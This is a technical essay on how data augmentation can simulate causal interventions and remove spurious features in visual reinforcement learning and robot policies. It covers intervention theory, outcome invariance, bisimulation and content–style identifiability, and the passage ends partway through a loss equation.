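# Data augmentation as a stand-in for interventions: separating causal from spurious features in visual reinforcement learning

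## Spurious features in learning from images, and what an intervention is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent works from images, either camera frames or the output of a simulator, and these show more than the task requires. A frame of a robot at work contains the object to grasp, but also the wall, the lamp and the tabletop. If the colour of the tabletop happens to correlate with reward during training, the agent can learn to depend on it and then fail when the tabletop is a different colour.

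Data augmentation means training on altered copies of an observation while keeping its label, action or value target the same. It is the usual easy way to counter reliance on spurious features. Since about 2020, several groups have explained its success in causal terms, with the altered image standing in for an experiment in which someone alters the scene.

The problem persists in larger models. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large pretrained networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) note in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* that VLA success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, can drop from 95% to below 30% under modest changes in lighting or background.

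### From hidden state to image to action

At each time step the environment is in some state s. For a robot arm, s consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the object it should reach. The agent takes an action a, the environment returns a reward r(s, a), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is at most 1.

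The agent receives only an image o, which a rendering function produces from s and a context c. The context covers whatever changes the picture without changing the task. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write this as o = φ_c(s) and give floor colour and background style as typical parts of c. On a physical robot, the room and the camera take the place of the rendering function. A single image does not show speed, so Ma's group assumes that the agent receives a stack of three consecutive frames.

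Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, analyse the case where the context c does not affect rewards or transitions. A policy π(a | o) gives the probability of each action for each image. Averaging its output over the images that a state s can produce under context c gives an induced policy π_c(a | s), which links states to actions directly. For policies that act on the current image alone, they prove that the difference in return between two contexts equals the difference in return between the two induced policies in the same underlying task. So if a new table colour halves a robot arm's success rate, it does so by changing the actions the policy takes in the same states, not by making the task harder. A policy is invariant to table colour if π_c(a | s) is the same for every colour.

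Such a policy usually consists of more than one network. An encoder turns the image into a shorter vector, called the representation. In *PAMD* (2026), a typical case, the encoder has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a linear layer that outputs the vector. An actor takes the vector and outputs a probability distribution over actions. A critic uses the same vector to estimate the expected return, and its estimates guide the actor's updates. The encoder in *PAMD* is trained jointly with the critic, so anything in the image that helps predict return in the training data can end up in the representation, even if it does not influence return.

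Imitation learning, the usual first stage of training for VLAs, does not use rewards. In its simplest form, described in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), the network learns from recorded pairs of observations and expert actions to assign a high probability to the expert's action.

### A red target on a blue table

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a red target on a table. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simulated arms on such tasks in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, varying the table's colour. The numbers in the following example are invented. A laboratory gathers half of its training episodes at bench 1, which has a blue table, and half at bench 2, which has a white one. A shelf fills the right side of bench 1, so the target lies on the left in 90% of the episodes there. At bench 2 the shelf is on the left, so the target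 lies on the left in only 10%.

In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The bench has arrows to the table colour and the target position, and both of these have arrows to the image. The image has an arrow to the arm's action, and the action and the target position have arrows to the reward. The table colour has no arrow to the target position and no direct arrow to the reward. The colour can therefore affect the reward only through the image and the action, which happens only if the policy responds to it.

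The bench is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither influences the other. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) call the resulting correlation spurious and give an example from driving. Traffic is usually dense in daylight because people travel by day, and a car that has learned this correlation can fail when a special event causes heavy traffic at night. In the laboratory, target position is a causal feature and table colour is a spurious one.

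A feature is causal if it influences present or future reward. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities, because these determine where the cart and pole will be next.

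One policy for the arm moves to wherever the red target is and succeeds every time. Another moves left if the table is blue and right if it is white. The second policy succeeds in 90% of the training episodes, so it looks decent but slightly noisy. In a laboratory where table colour and target position are unrelated, it succeeds half the time, and in one where the pairing is reversed, it succeeds 10% of the time.

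A network can settle on colour even though the target-seeking policy earns more in training, partly because the table fills much of the frame, while the target is a small patch that the network must locate. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe shortcut learning this way, saying that a network can rely on a feature because it is easy to extract, even where another feature predicts the right action better. If the pairing were perfect rather than 90%, the training data would contain no evidence for preferring one policy to the other. Even at 90%, colour usually predicts the right action in training, and Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) remark in *Causal Machine Learning* that it would be wasteful for a model to ignore a predictive signal when nothing in training discourages its use.

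In one experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm failed in this way after learning from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations used two strategies, each more common with one background colour, and pulling the book out horizontally was more common with white. In tests against a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded 44% of the time.

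Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately correlated camera viewpoint with object position in simulated training data. Each training set had two halves, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, and the tests swapped the pairing. When each half had little variety and the two halves differed greatly, all three policies they trained had a success rate of zero in the swapped tests, including one that started from a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets.

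### Intervention, soft intervention and counterfactual

An intervention, written do(·), sets or randomises a variable from outside, so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Kaddour's survey distinguishes this "doing" from "seeing", and the bench example shows how much the two can differ.

The joint distribution of the three variables behind the picture factorises along the arrows:

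p(bench, colour, position) = p(bench) · p(colour | bench) · p(position | bench).

Seeing a blue table means picking out the episodes in which the table happened to be blue. These all come from bench 1, so p(left | blue) = 0.9. Now let an assistant lay a blue cloth over the table at both benches. The factor p(colour | bench) drops out, since the bench no longer has any say in the colour, and the other two factors stay as they were:

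p(left | do(blue)) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5.

If the assistant tosses a coin before each episode to choose a blue or white cloth, table colour carries no information about the target in the new data. The policy that relies on colour now succeeds in half of the training episodes, so training no longer favours it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) states that relying on the correlation no longer brings any benefit after the intervention.

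A soft intervention changes the mechanism that generates a variable without cutting it off from its causes. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) distinguishes soft interventions by whether the variable's original causes still influence it afterwards. Suppose the assistant is less thorough, and the table ends up blue in 60% of the episodes at bench 1 and 40% of those at bench 2. The bench still affects the colour, but less than before. Among the episodes with a blue table, the target now lies on the left in 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 58%, down from 90%, so a policy still gains a little from using colour. Zhang's group treats each training environment as the result of either a do-intervention or a soft intervention on a single variable.

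A counterfactual concerns one particular case that has already happened. For a stored frame with a blue table and the target at the far left, we might ask what the frame would have looked like had the table been white. Kaddour and his co-authors would first infer from the frame everything that went into it, such as the pose of the arm, the position of the target and the angle of the light. They would then set the table colour to white and render the scene again with all the rest unchanged. They note that sampling images under do, an ordinary intervention on the background, can give a very diverse set, while sampling from the counterfactual distribution gives images that look identical except for the background.

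Data augmentation is more like a counterfactual than like choosing the table's colour by coin toss. It changes something in an existing frame and keeps the recorded action. If every frame appeared in training equally often with a blue table and with a white one, always with the same action, colour would no longer predict the action, even though nobody had changed the physical table.

### What it takes to randomise the scene itself

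Choosing the tablecloth by coin toss breaks the spurious correlation, but it requires control of the scene. A laboratory can buy different tablecloths, but a company with stored driving videos cannot change the weather in which they were filmed. Recorded demonstrations likewise keep whatever correlations were present at the time.

Someone must also know which variable to vary. A person may notice the table colour, but the two benches may also differ in the overhead lamp, the camera height and the cable in the corner of the picture, and a network could use any of these just as well. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* gives part of this work to the agent, which receives a special reward for behaviour that tests a doubtful correlation and then collects new data. However, the causal model uses features that a hand-designed function computes from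 the observation, so a person has already chosen the variables.

Adding variety to the training data breaks a spurious correlation only if the new values are chosen independently of the target. In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in their training data from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero in the swapped tests. Similarly, ten table colours would not help the arm if each colour always appeared with one target position.

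### Before and after rendering

In a simulator, the designer controls the whole scene, and domain randomisation uses this control to vary rendering settings such as textures and lights during training. Texture randomisation changes surface patterns and colours at random but leaves shapes and positions in place. Mozifian and colleagues call such changes rendering interventions because they act on the function that turns state into image. Changing the camera angle is also a rendering intervention.

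In the same terminology, post-rendering interventions act on the finished image, and data augmentation is one form of them. Ma and colleagues distinguish augmentation by what it can access, which is the observation but not the simulator's internal parameters. This makes it convenient, because it works on any stored image, whether from a simulator or a camera. But an image contains only pixels, without the renderer's list of objects. A renderer can recolour the table and leave the target red, while a hue shift across the whole image changes both.

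The distinction is not always clear. Mozifian's group counts pasting natural video into the background as a rendering intervention, although image processing can do this without the simulator.

A handful of transformations account for most of the work on images:

- Random crop or shift cuts a window out of the image at a random position. Grooten and Vanschoren pad a 224 × 224 image by 10 pixels on each side and crop it back to size.
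- Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast, saturation or hue by random amounts.
- Random convolution passes the image through one convolutional layer with random weights, which alters colour and texture and largely preserves shapes.
- Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated picture m, as (1 − α)o + αm, often with α = 0.5.
- Masking, or cutout, covers one or more rectangles with a plain or random colour.

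None of these operations changes only the table. Jitter and random convolution can change the target's colour, which an arm needs if it has to reach the red object. Mozifian and her co-authors warn that changing the goal's colour makes the observation inconsistent with the reward. A crop can cut the target off, and a mask can cover it. Mirroring the image, which is routine in image classification, would move the target to the other side of the table while the recorded action still pointed to the original side.

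A spurious feature can also be a location rather than a colour. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of a computer-generated level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin gives a reward, and the level ends when the agent collects it, dies or has used 1,000 time steps. Throughout training, reaching the coin therefore coincides with reaching the right-hand end, and in a later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), an agent ran on past the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere would separate the two, but that changes the level itself, whereas recolouring the image leaves the coin where it is.

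Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, argued that augmentation can nevertheless simulate data from an intervention if the transformation is suitable. This is plausible for the blue table but much less so for the coin, which raises the question of when changing an image can substitute for changing the environment.

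## Theory: when changing an image is equivalent to an intervention

A blue table edited to appear white in an image can look exactly like a table covered with a white cloth. Ilse and colleagues formalized this idea by giving a condition under which training on altered images is equivalent to training on data from an experiment.

They study image classification with photographs from several domains, such as different landscapes. In their causal graph, a hidden confounder c influences both the domain d and the label y. The domain influences one set of scene features, h_d, and the label influences another, h_y. The image depends on both sets, so x = f(h_d, h_y). In their example, c is the country where someone took the photograph, d is the landscape and y is the animal. The landscape's colours and textures belong to h_d, and the animal's shape belongs to h_y. A photograph from Switzerland is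 more likely to show a cow than a camel, and a pasture than a desert, so a classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass. In the laboratory with two benches, c is the bench, d is the table, h_d is the table's colour, y is the target's position and h_y is the target's appearance in the scene.

An experimenter could break the correlation by moving cows into the desert, which is an intervention on d. Spreading sand over the pasture, an intervention on h_d, would work just as well because the landscape affects the image only through h_d. Suppose the experimenter sets h_d to a random value ξ, independent of everything else. The new image is f(ξ, h_y), the label is still y, and the look of the landscape no longer predicts the animal.

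An augmentation starts from the finished image instead. It simulates the experiment if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

Ilse's group named this property intervention-augmentation equivariance. They draw it as a commutative diagram, in which two routes from the same features lead to the same image:

(h_d, h_y) → render → x → augment → x_aug

(h_d, h_y) → intervene → (do(h_d), h_y) → render → x_aug

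If the equation holds and the new value of h_d is drawn from the same distribution as ξ, the pair (x_aug, y) has the same distribution as a pair from the real experiment. Augmentation and the experiment both leave the label and h_y unchanged, and in both h_d no longer depends on c. Each altered photograph is a counterfactual that shows the same cow on different ground. Generating many random versions of every photograph averages over these counterfactuals, which gives the interventional distribution p(x, y | do(h_d)).

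*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) contains a matching result for a spurious attribute with K possible values. Each training example gets K versions, one for each value. If every version is exactly what the example would have been if the attribute had that value, the expected error on the augmented data equals the expected error on data in which the attribute is uniformly distributed and unconfounded.

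Exact counterfactuals are hard to generate when an example fits more than one context. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) analyses programs that guess the most likely context of an example and generate a counterfactual from that guess. In one case, a model is trained to predict how helpful product reviews are. The program assumes that a review with a positive tone comes from a satisfied customer, ignoring the possibility that the customer dislikes the product and is being sarcastic. A model trained on the resulting counterfactuals may not become invariant to spurious features.

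Random changes avoid part of this difficulty because they do not require knowing the original value of h_d. Giving every image the same table colour would also break the correlation, but a program would first have to work out the table's original colour and lighting. Ilse and his co-authors cite a comparison on tissue images from nine laboratories, each with its own staining and scanner, in which random colour changes led to better results than normalising all images to a common colour. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the original colours.

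### Hue rotation and shuffled colour channels

Many common augmentations form a mathematical group, a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, so changing it is a rotation. Shuffling the red, green and blue channels applies one of six permutations.

Let g be a transformation in such a group. Suppose that transforming the features before rendering has the same effect as transforming the image afterwards, so g·f(h_d, h_y) = f(g·h_d, g·h_y). Suppose also that g leaves the label's features alone, so g·h_y = h_y. Then

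aug(x) = g·f(h_d, h_y) = f(g·h_d, g·h_y) = f(g·h_d, h_y),

which is the required condition, with g·h_d as the intervention.

The second assumption fails for the robot arm's red target, as a linear case from Ilse and colleagues illustrates. Let x = C·h_d + D·h_y + e, where C and D are matrices and e is a constant or noise term, and let the augmentation multiply x by a permutation matrix A. The augmentation simulates an intervention on h_d if AD = D and Ae = e. The first condition means that the shuffle doesn't change what h_y contributes to the image. In a single pixel with three colour channels, a white target adds equally to all three, so D = (1, 1, 1), which no shuffle changes. A red target adds only to the first, so D = (1, 0, 0), and a shuffle can turn it into (0, 1, 0), which is green.

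Even where the equation holds, the correlation may remain. Hue rotation turns the blue table red, green or purple but leaves the white table white, because pure white has no hue. Shuffling the channels also leaves it white. A network could still tell the two benches apart by whether the table has any colour. With a blue table and a green one, rotating by a uniformly random angle would work, because both tables would be equally likely to have any hue. Rotating by at most ten degrees would leave the blue table bluish and the green one greenish, so the bench would still influence the colour. The condition therefore has to hold for the right features, and the random changes have to be wide enough to hide the original values.

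### Changing too little or too much

Ilse and colleagues caution that their derivation assumes the augmentation changes all of h_d. In a real application there is usually no way to check this. An augmentation may change only some of the features that depend on the domain, and it may also change some that depend on the label. Their algorithm for selecting augmentations measures how well a classifier can still recognise the domain, which tests for only the first problem.

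They tested both in a synthetic regression. The input had ten dimensions, five from h_d and five from h_y, and a hidden confounder made h_d predictive of the outcome during training but not at test time. The augmentation added uniform noise between −10 and 10 to some of the dimensions. With noise on all five dimensions of h_d and none of h_y, the error matched that of a model using h_y alone. Noise on h_y raised the error. But as long as the noise covered at least three of the five dimensions of h_d, the error was still lower than with no augmentation, even when some of h_y was noisy too. An imperfect augmentation can be worth using if it removes more misleading information than useful information.

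An augmentation can preserve the label and still reduce accuracy, so practitioners are too loose when they describe a safe augmentation as one that preserves the label, as they often do. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Ilse's group found that random rotation alone caused a drastic drop in accuracy, even though rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label. They argue that a classifier benefits from animals and people usually being upright, and that random rotation removes this clue.

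### Outcome invariance

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, do without the division into h_d and h_y. They also reverse the direction of causation. In the cow example, the animal determines the picture, whereas here an input X influences an outcome Y:

Y = f(X) + ξ.

The function f is the causal effect of X on Y. The remainder ξ has mean zero and includes the effect of a hidden confounder that also influences X. An ordinary regression of Y on X therefore estimates f plus the part of ξ that X predicts. More data from the same distribution does not help, because X and ξ are correlated in that distribution.

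An augmentation is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g and input x. Akbar's group give the example of telling cats from dogs, where rotating a picture doesn't change its true label. A designer can know that f has this invariance without knowing f itself.

They use this property to show that augmentation is equivalent to a soft intervention. Let τ be the mechanism that produces X, and suppose an intervention applies a random transformation G after τ. The input becomes GX, and the outcome becomes f(GX) + ξ. By outcome invariance, this equals f(X) + ξ, which is the original Y. The intervention therefore produces the pair (GX, Y), as augmentation does, so the two distributions are identical. The intervention is soft because GX still depends on everything that influenced X. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) also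 interprets augmentation through soft interventions, in a model where the unchanged factors (content) may influence the changed ones (style).

Theorem 3 in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation* shows when such a change is useful in a linear model with Gaussian variables, where the augmentation adds noise in directions that f ignores. It compares predictors by causal excess risk, which is how much a predictor's squared error exceeds that of f when X is set independently of the confounder. With infinite data, augmentation never increases this risk, and it lowers the risk if and only if it perturbs X along spurious features. Formally, the risk stays the same exactly when E[GX | G], the shift that the augmentation causes, is orthogonal to E[X | ξ], the shift that accompanies the confounded part of the outcome.

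The proof compares the error in the learned weights with and without augmentation. Without augmentation, the error is Σ_X⁻¹ E[Xξ], where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the inputs and E[Xξ] measures how strongly each input correlates with ξ. Augmentation changes this to (Σ_X + Σ_G)⁻¹ E[Xξ], where Σ_G is the covariance of the added noise. The noise does not change E[Xξ], but it makes the matrix larger in the directions it covers, so the inverse becomes smaller.

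### A worked example

Let x1, u and n be independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

y = x1 + u and x2 = u + n.

A model has to predict y from x1 and x2. Of these two features, only x1 influences y. A hidden variable u influences both y and x2, so x2 is a spurious feature.

Least squares gives x1 its correct weight of 1, because x1 is independent of the other two variables. The weight on x2 is its covariance with y, which is 1, divided by its variance, which is 2, giving 1/2. If we instead train on copies of the data in which x2 has extra independent noise of variance v and y is unchanged, the covariance stays at 1 but the variance rises to 2 + v, so the weight falls to 1/(2 + v).

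Suppose x2 becomes independent of u at test time and keeps its variance of 2. With a weight of w on x2, the prediction error is u − w·x2, and the mean squared error is 1 + 2w². If the correlation persists instead, the mean squared error on clean data is (1 − w)² + w².

| Noise variance on x2 | Weight on x2 | Squared error, correlation persists | Squared error, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
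| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.02 |

A model with no weight on x2 would have an error of 1 in both columns. Augmentation reduces the error in the last column but increases it in the column before. If the test data are certain to have the same correlation as the training data, it is better not to augment x2.

Adding noise to the wrong input makes the model worse. If x1 receives noise of variance 1 and y stays the same, the weight on x1 drops from 1 to 1/2, although the true effect is 1. The weight on x2 remains 1/2, and the error once the correlation is removed rises from 1.5 to 1.75. This augmentation is not outcome-invariant, so Theorem 3 does not cover it. With noise of variance 1 on x1 and variance 8 on x2, this error is 1.27, which is worse than adding noise to x2 alone but better than no augmentation, as in the synthetic test by Ilse and colleagues.

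Adding noise to a third input that is unrelated to all the others changes nothing, and its weight stays at zero. In a camera image, this input could be a chair colour that varies at random between episodes.

### Augmentation as an instrument

Economists have long used instrumental variables to estimate the effect of X on Y when a confounder influences both. An instrumental variable is a source of variation in X that is independent of the confounder and affects Y only through X. For example, an economist can use changes in consumers' tastes to estimate how demand affects a producer's price, because tastes affect the price only through demand.

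The random transformation G resembles an instrument because it changes the input and is independent of the confounder. However, f is invariant to G, so G has no effect on the outcome, and a regression that relies on G alone is underdetermined. In the worked example, the noise on x2 shifts x2 and leaves y unchanged, so the regression correctly gives x2 zero weight. The noise contains no information about x1, so any weight on x1 fits equally well.

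Akbar and colleagues call such a variable IV-like. They combine the usual loss of instrumental-variable regression with the ordinary prediction error multiplied by a constant α. In the example, adding the prediction error term restores the weight of 1 on x1. The weight on x2 is 1/(2 + v(1 + 1/α)), so the method acts like plain augmentation with 1 + 1/α times as much noise. With v = 2 and α = 1/3, the weight is 0.1, the same as plain augmentation gives with v = 8.

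They prove the general form of this result for their linear model. The combined loss selects the predictor with the lowest error under the worst transformation in a set, rather than under an average one, so it uses the augmentation adversarially. The set grows as α shrinks.

In simulations, Akbar's group used 2,048 samples with 32 input dimensions and added noise in all 31 directions that f ignores. The error of ordinary regression rose with the strength of the confounding. Augmentation brought the estimate closer to f, and the IV-like method brought it closer still. Regression on the instrument alone was unstable. Intermediate values of α worked best, although in theory very small ones should work best with infinite data. The group constructed the noise using the true f, which nobody has in practice, but the results were similar when they included each of the 31 directions with a probability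 of only two thirds. They kept the augmented datasets the same size as the originals, so the gains did not come from having more examples.

The real data came from an optical device. A laptop screen displayed 3 × 3-pixel images, a webcam recorded them, and a photodiode measured the light as a voltage. A hidden variable controlled two small lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the photodiode. The task was to estimate how the image affects the voltage. The table gives the average error over 12 datasets, on a scale where 0 means the method recovered the true effect and 1 means it found only confounding.

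| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| Augmentation, IV-like regression | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Augmentation, instrument alone | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |

For the IV-like method, the table uses the variant that chooses α by estimating the strength of the confounding. Standard errors in the first three rows are between 0.075 and 0.09. Augmentation clearly helped, and the choice of augmentation mattered. The ranking would fit a photodiode that responds mainly to the total light from the screen, because shuffling the pixels would then leave the voltage almost unchanged, while adding noise to them would change it more.

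The case for the IV-like step is weaker. It noticeably lowered the average error only with Gaussian noise, and even then by less than one standard error. Akbar's group still describe it as dominating plain augmentation. With rotations and flips, an older method called invariant causal prediction did better than both, with an error of 0.544.

The last test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training and the relation is reversed at test time. Small random changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position improved results substantially over ordinary training, and the IV-like method with α chosen by cross-validation performed best overall.

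Theorem 3 led Akbar and his co-authors to recommend generous use of outcome-invariant augmentations, since at worst they should do no harm. This does not always hold in practice, because rotation, their own example of outcome invariance, reduced accuracy on PACS. The theorem measures how close a linear predictor comes to f when nothing else about the input is informative. The animals in the PACS test images were still mostly upright, so orientation remained useful, just as x2 remains useful in the worked example if its correlation with y persists. The theorem also assumes exact invariance, and Akbar's group leave approximate invariance to future work.

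### Bisimulation: what must stay the same in reinforcement learning

In classification, an augmentation must preserve the label. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions have consequences over many steps, so an augmentation that preserves the immediate reward could still change later rewards. Mozifian and colleagues therefore use bisimulation, a relation between states that behave alike.

Bisimulation sorts states into groups. Two states s1 and s2 may share a group if, for every action a,

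R(s1, a) = R(s2, a) and P(B | s1, a) = P(B | s2, a) for every group B.

R is the expected reward, and P(B | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group B. The definition is recursive because the condition that defines the groups refers to those groups, so two states in the same group have the same expected rewards under action sequences of any length. The coarsest bisimulation is the one with the fewest groups.

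Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that washes dishes. The wallpaper makes no difference to the task, so states that differ only in wallpaper can share a group, but states with different dishes or amounts of dirt cannot. For the arm at the two benches, if the state includes the table's colour, two states with the same joint angles, joint speeds and target position belong in the same group, because they give the same reward for any action and their next states also differ only in colour. Two states with different joint speeds may give the same reward now, but they lead to different next states, so they must be in separate groups.

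Exact groups are impractical for continuous states, because a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two of them. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

d(s1, s2) = max over a of (1 − k)·|R(s1, a) − R(s2, a)| + k·W(P(· | s1, a), P(· | s2, a)).

The constant k, between 0 and 1, balances present reward against future states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other by moving probability from state to state. This effort is measured with d itself.

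Small errors in a representation can add up over time. In a bound by Zhang's group, if the errors are at most J_R in rewards and J_D in transitions, the estimated value of an action can be off by up to (J_R + γ·L·J_D)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and L describes how smoothly values vary. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies errors by 100, so an error of 0.01 in each reward could put the value off by 1.

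### Two theorems on interventions for agents

Mozifian and colleagues state two results. Theorem 1 applies when the state consists of variables X1 to Xn that have a linear Gaussian relationship with the reward. If the training data include an intervention on each variable, it is possible to identify which of them directly cause the reward.

The result comes from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which tests whether each set of variables predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment. The variables common to all the sets that pass are causes. In the worked example, suppose one environment is the original data, a second fixes x1 at a value other than its mean, and a third does the same for x2. The set {x1} passes because y − x1 equals u in every environment. The set {x1, x2} fails because the weight of 1/2 on x2 is wrong in the environment that fixes x2. The set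 {x2} and the empty set fail because fixing x1 shifts the average of y. Only {x1} passes, so x1 is the cause.

This procedure needs interventions that an augmentation can't provide. If the only intervention is on x2, both {x1} and the empty set pass. These sets share no variable, so the method rules out x2 but doesn't identify x1 as a cause. It also needs interventions on the causes, with outcomes that change accordingly. Researchers can do this in a laboratory by moving the target and recording a new action, but an augmentation keeps the old action, so it has to leave the target where it is.

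The theorem also requires measurements of all the variables, but an agent that learns from images has only pixels. If a designer could list all the variables and intervene on each, most of the original problem would already be solved.

The theorem identifies only the direct causes of immediate reward, but an agent also needs the causes of those causes. Zhang and colleagues find them by applying the theorem again to each variable it identifies. They also show that incomplete interventions can leave an irrelevant variable in the representation. If a lamp has the same brightness in every training environment, for example, a representation that includes the brightness passes every test that the training data allow, but it can fail when the brightness changes.

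Mozifian's group draw a practical lesson that holds despite these limits: a property such as texture has to vary across the training environments, but its values do not have to be realistic. The textures used in training need not look like anything the robot will ever see.

Under Theorem 2, any intervention is valid if the resulting task is bisimilar to the original. Recolouring the table meets this condition, but moving the target without changing the reward does not. The argument is that causal methods allow interventions on any variable except the outcome, which for an agent includes future reward and everything that leads to it. These are the features that the coarsest bisimulation retains.

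Mozifian and her co-authors define "valid" as having a positive effect on generalisation, but preserving the task does not guarantee that effect. Leaving every image unchanged also gives a bisimilar task, and it has no effect. Recolouring the chair that varies at random gives a bisimilar task too, and in the linear example the corresponding noise leaves every weight the same. Mozifian and her co-authors themselves warn in their introduction that randomising irrelevant factors, or varying the right ones by too much or too little, can make transfer to the real world worse. The theorem is more convincing as a condition for not corrupting the task. Improving generalisation also requires the condition from Akbar and colleagues that the change affects something the model would otherwise use wrongly.

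Even as a safety condition, bisimilarity of the underlying task is insufficient when the agent sees only the image. Zhang's group assumes that every image determines the underlying state. A mask that covers the target violates this assumption without changing the task, because two states that require different actions can then produce the same image, and no representation of that image can be right for both.

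### The circularity objection

One objection to all these results is that the designer seems to need to know in advance which features are causal and which are spurious, although the method was meant to find this out. Ilse's condition requires an augmentation that does not change h_y, outcome invariance requires knowing what f ignores, and bisimulation requires knowing what does not affect reward.

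The objection is right that the knowledge comes from outside the data. If table colour and target position were perfectly paired, the recordings alone could not show which of the two the arm should follow. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no way to learn the right symmetries from purely observational data. Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, describe augmentation as a way to add domain knowledge to a dataset. For instance, duplicating images in different tints adds the knowledge that tint may vary.

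But augmentation requires much less knowledge than the objection suggests, because the designer only has to know one class of changes that leaves the right action the same. The method of *Causal inference using invariant prediction* requires someone to list the variables, measure them and intervene on them. Suppose that the arm has to reach the only round object on the table, whatever its colour. A random convolution changes the colours of the table, the lamp, the wall and the cable together. The designer doesn't have to know which of them correlated with the target's position, label them in any image, or even notice the cable. Knowing what to ignore is also not the same as knowing the solution. In the simulations by Akbar and colleagues, the augmentation used all 31 directions that f ignores, and the model still had to learn from the data how strongly the outcome responds to the remaining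 one.

How far this reply holds depends on the task. If the task has a red target among blue ones, random convolution is no longer safe, and the designer has to find a narrower class of changes. In CoinRun, recolouring does not help because the spurious feature is a location. The designer would have to move the coin in the image and also work out the new correct action, which requires knowing that the coin is the goal.

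## Theory: which features a representation keeps and which it discards

In self-supervised learning, an encoder trains on images without rewards or labels, so it can learn before anyone has set a task. It receives two augmented versions of the same image, called views, and learns to turn both into nearly the same vector, which a policy can use later. Since there is no reward to separate useful features from useless ones, the augmentations largely determine which features end up in the vector.

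In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues worked out what an ideal encoder of this kind keeps. Their answer is an identifiability result, a proof that the data and training objective determine certain hidden variables up to a stated ambiguity.

### Content, style and the second view

Images come from hidden variables z through a rendering function f, so x = f(z). The variables divide into content c, which the augmentation never changes, and style s, which it can change. The second view is

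x̃ = f(c, s̃),

with the same content and a different style. An augmentation acts on pixels, but the theory describes it by its effect on the variables behind them.

The pair of views can be read as a counterfactual. Let content be c = f_c(u_c) and style be s = f_s(c, u_s), where u_c and u_s stand for everything else that went into the scene. This model does not allow style to influence content. Augmenting a stored frame corresponds to holding u_c and u_s at their actual values and replacing f_s with a mechanism that has an extra random input. Content stays the same and style changes, so the second view shows what the frame would have looked like if something had disturbed only its style.

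The proof requires both views to have exactly the same content. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, alone or with others, and when it changes, it must be able to take any value close to its old one. The rendering function must be smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, so two different scenes never produce the same image. The variables must also be continuous, and every combination of their values must be possible.

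This last condition permits correlation, but not a perfect correlation. At the two benches, a 90% pairing satisfies it because the target sometimes lies on the right of the blue table.

Under these assumptions, the encoder recovers the content c as a block, meaning that its output is h(c) for some invertible function h. The output therefore contains all the information about the content and nothing else. If the content is the target's coordinates a and b, the output could be (a, b), (a + b, a − b) or a nonlinear invertible function of a and b. An output that contained only a would not meet this definition, nor would one that also contained the table's colour.

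### Agreement and spread

The training objective has two parts. For an encoder g with outputs between 0 and 1, the loss is

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

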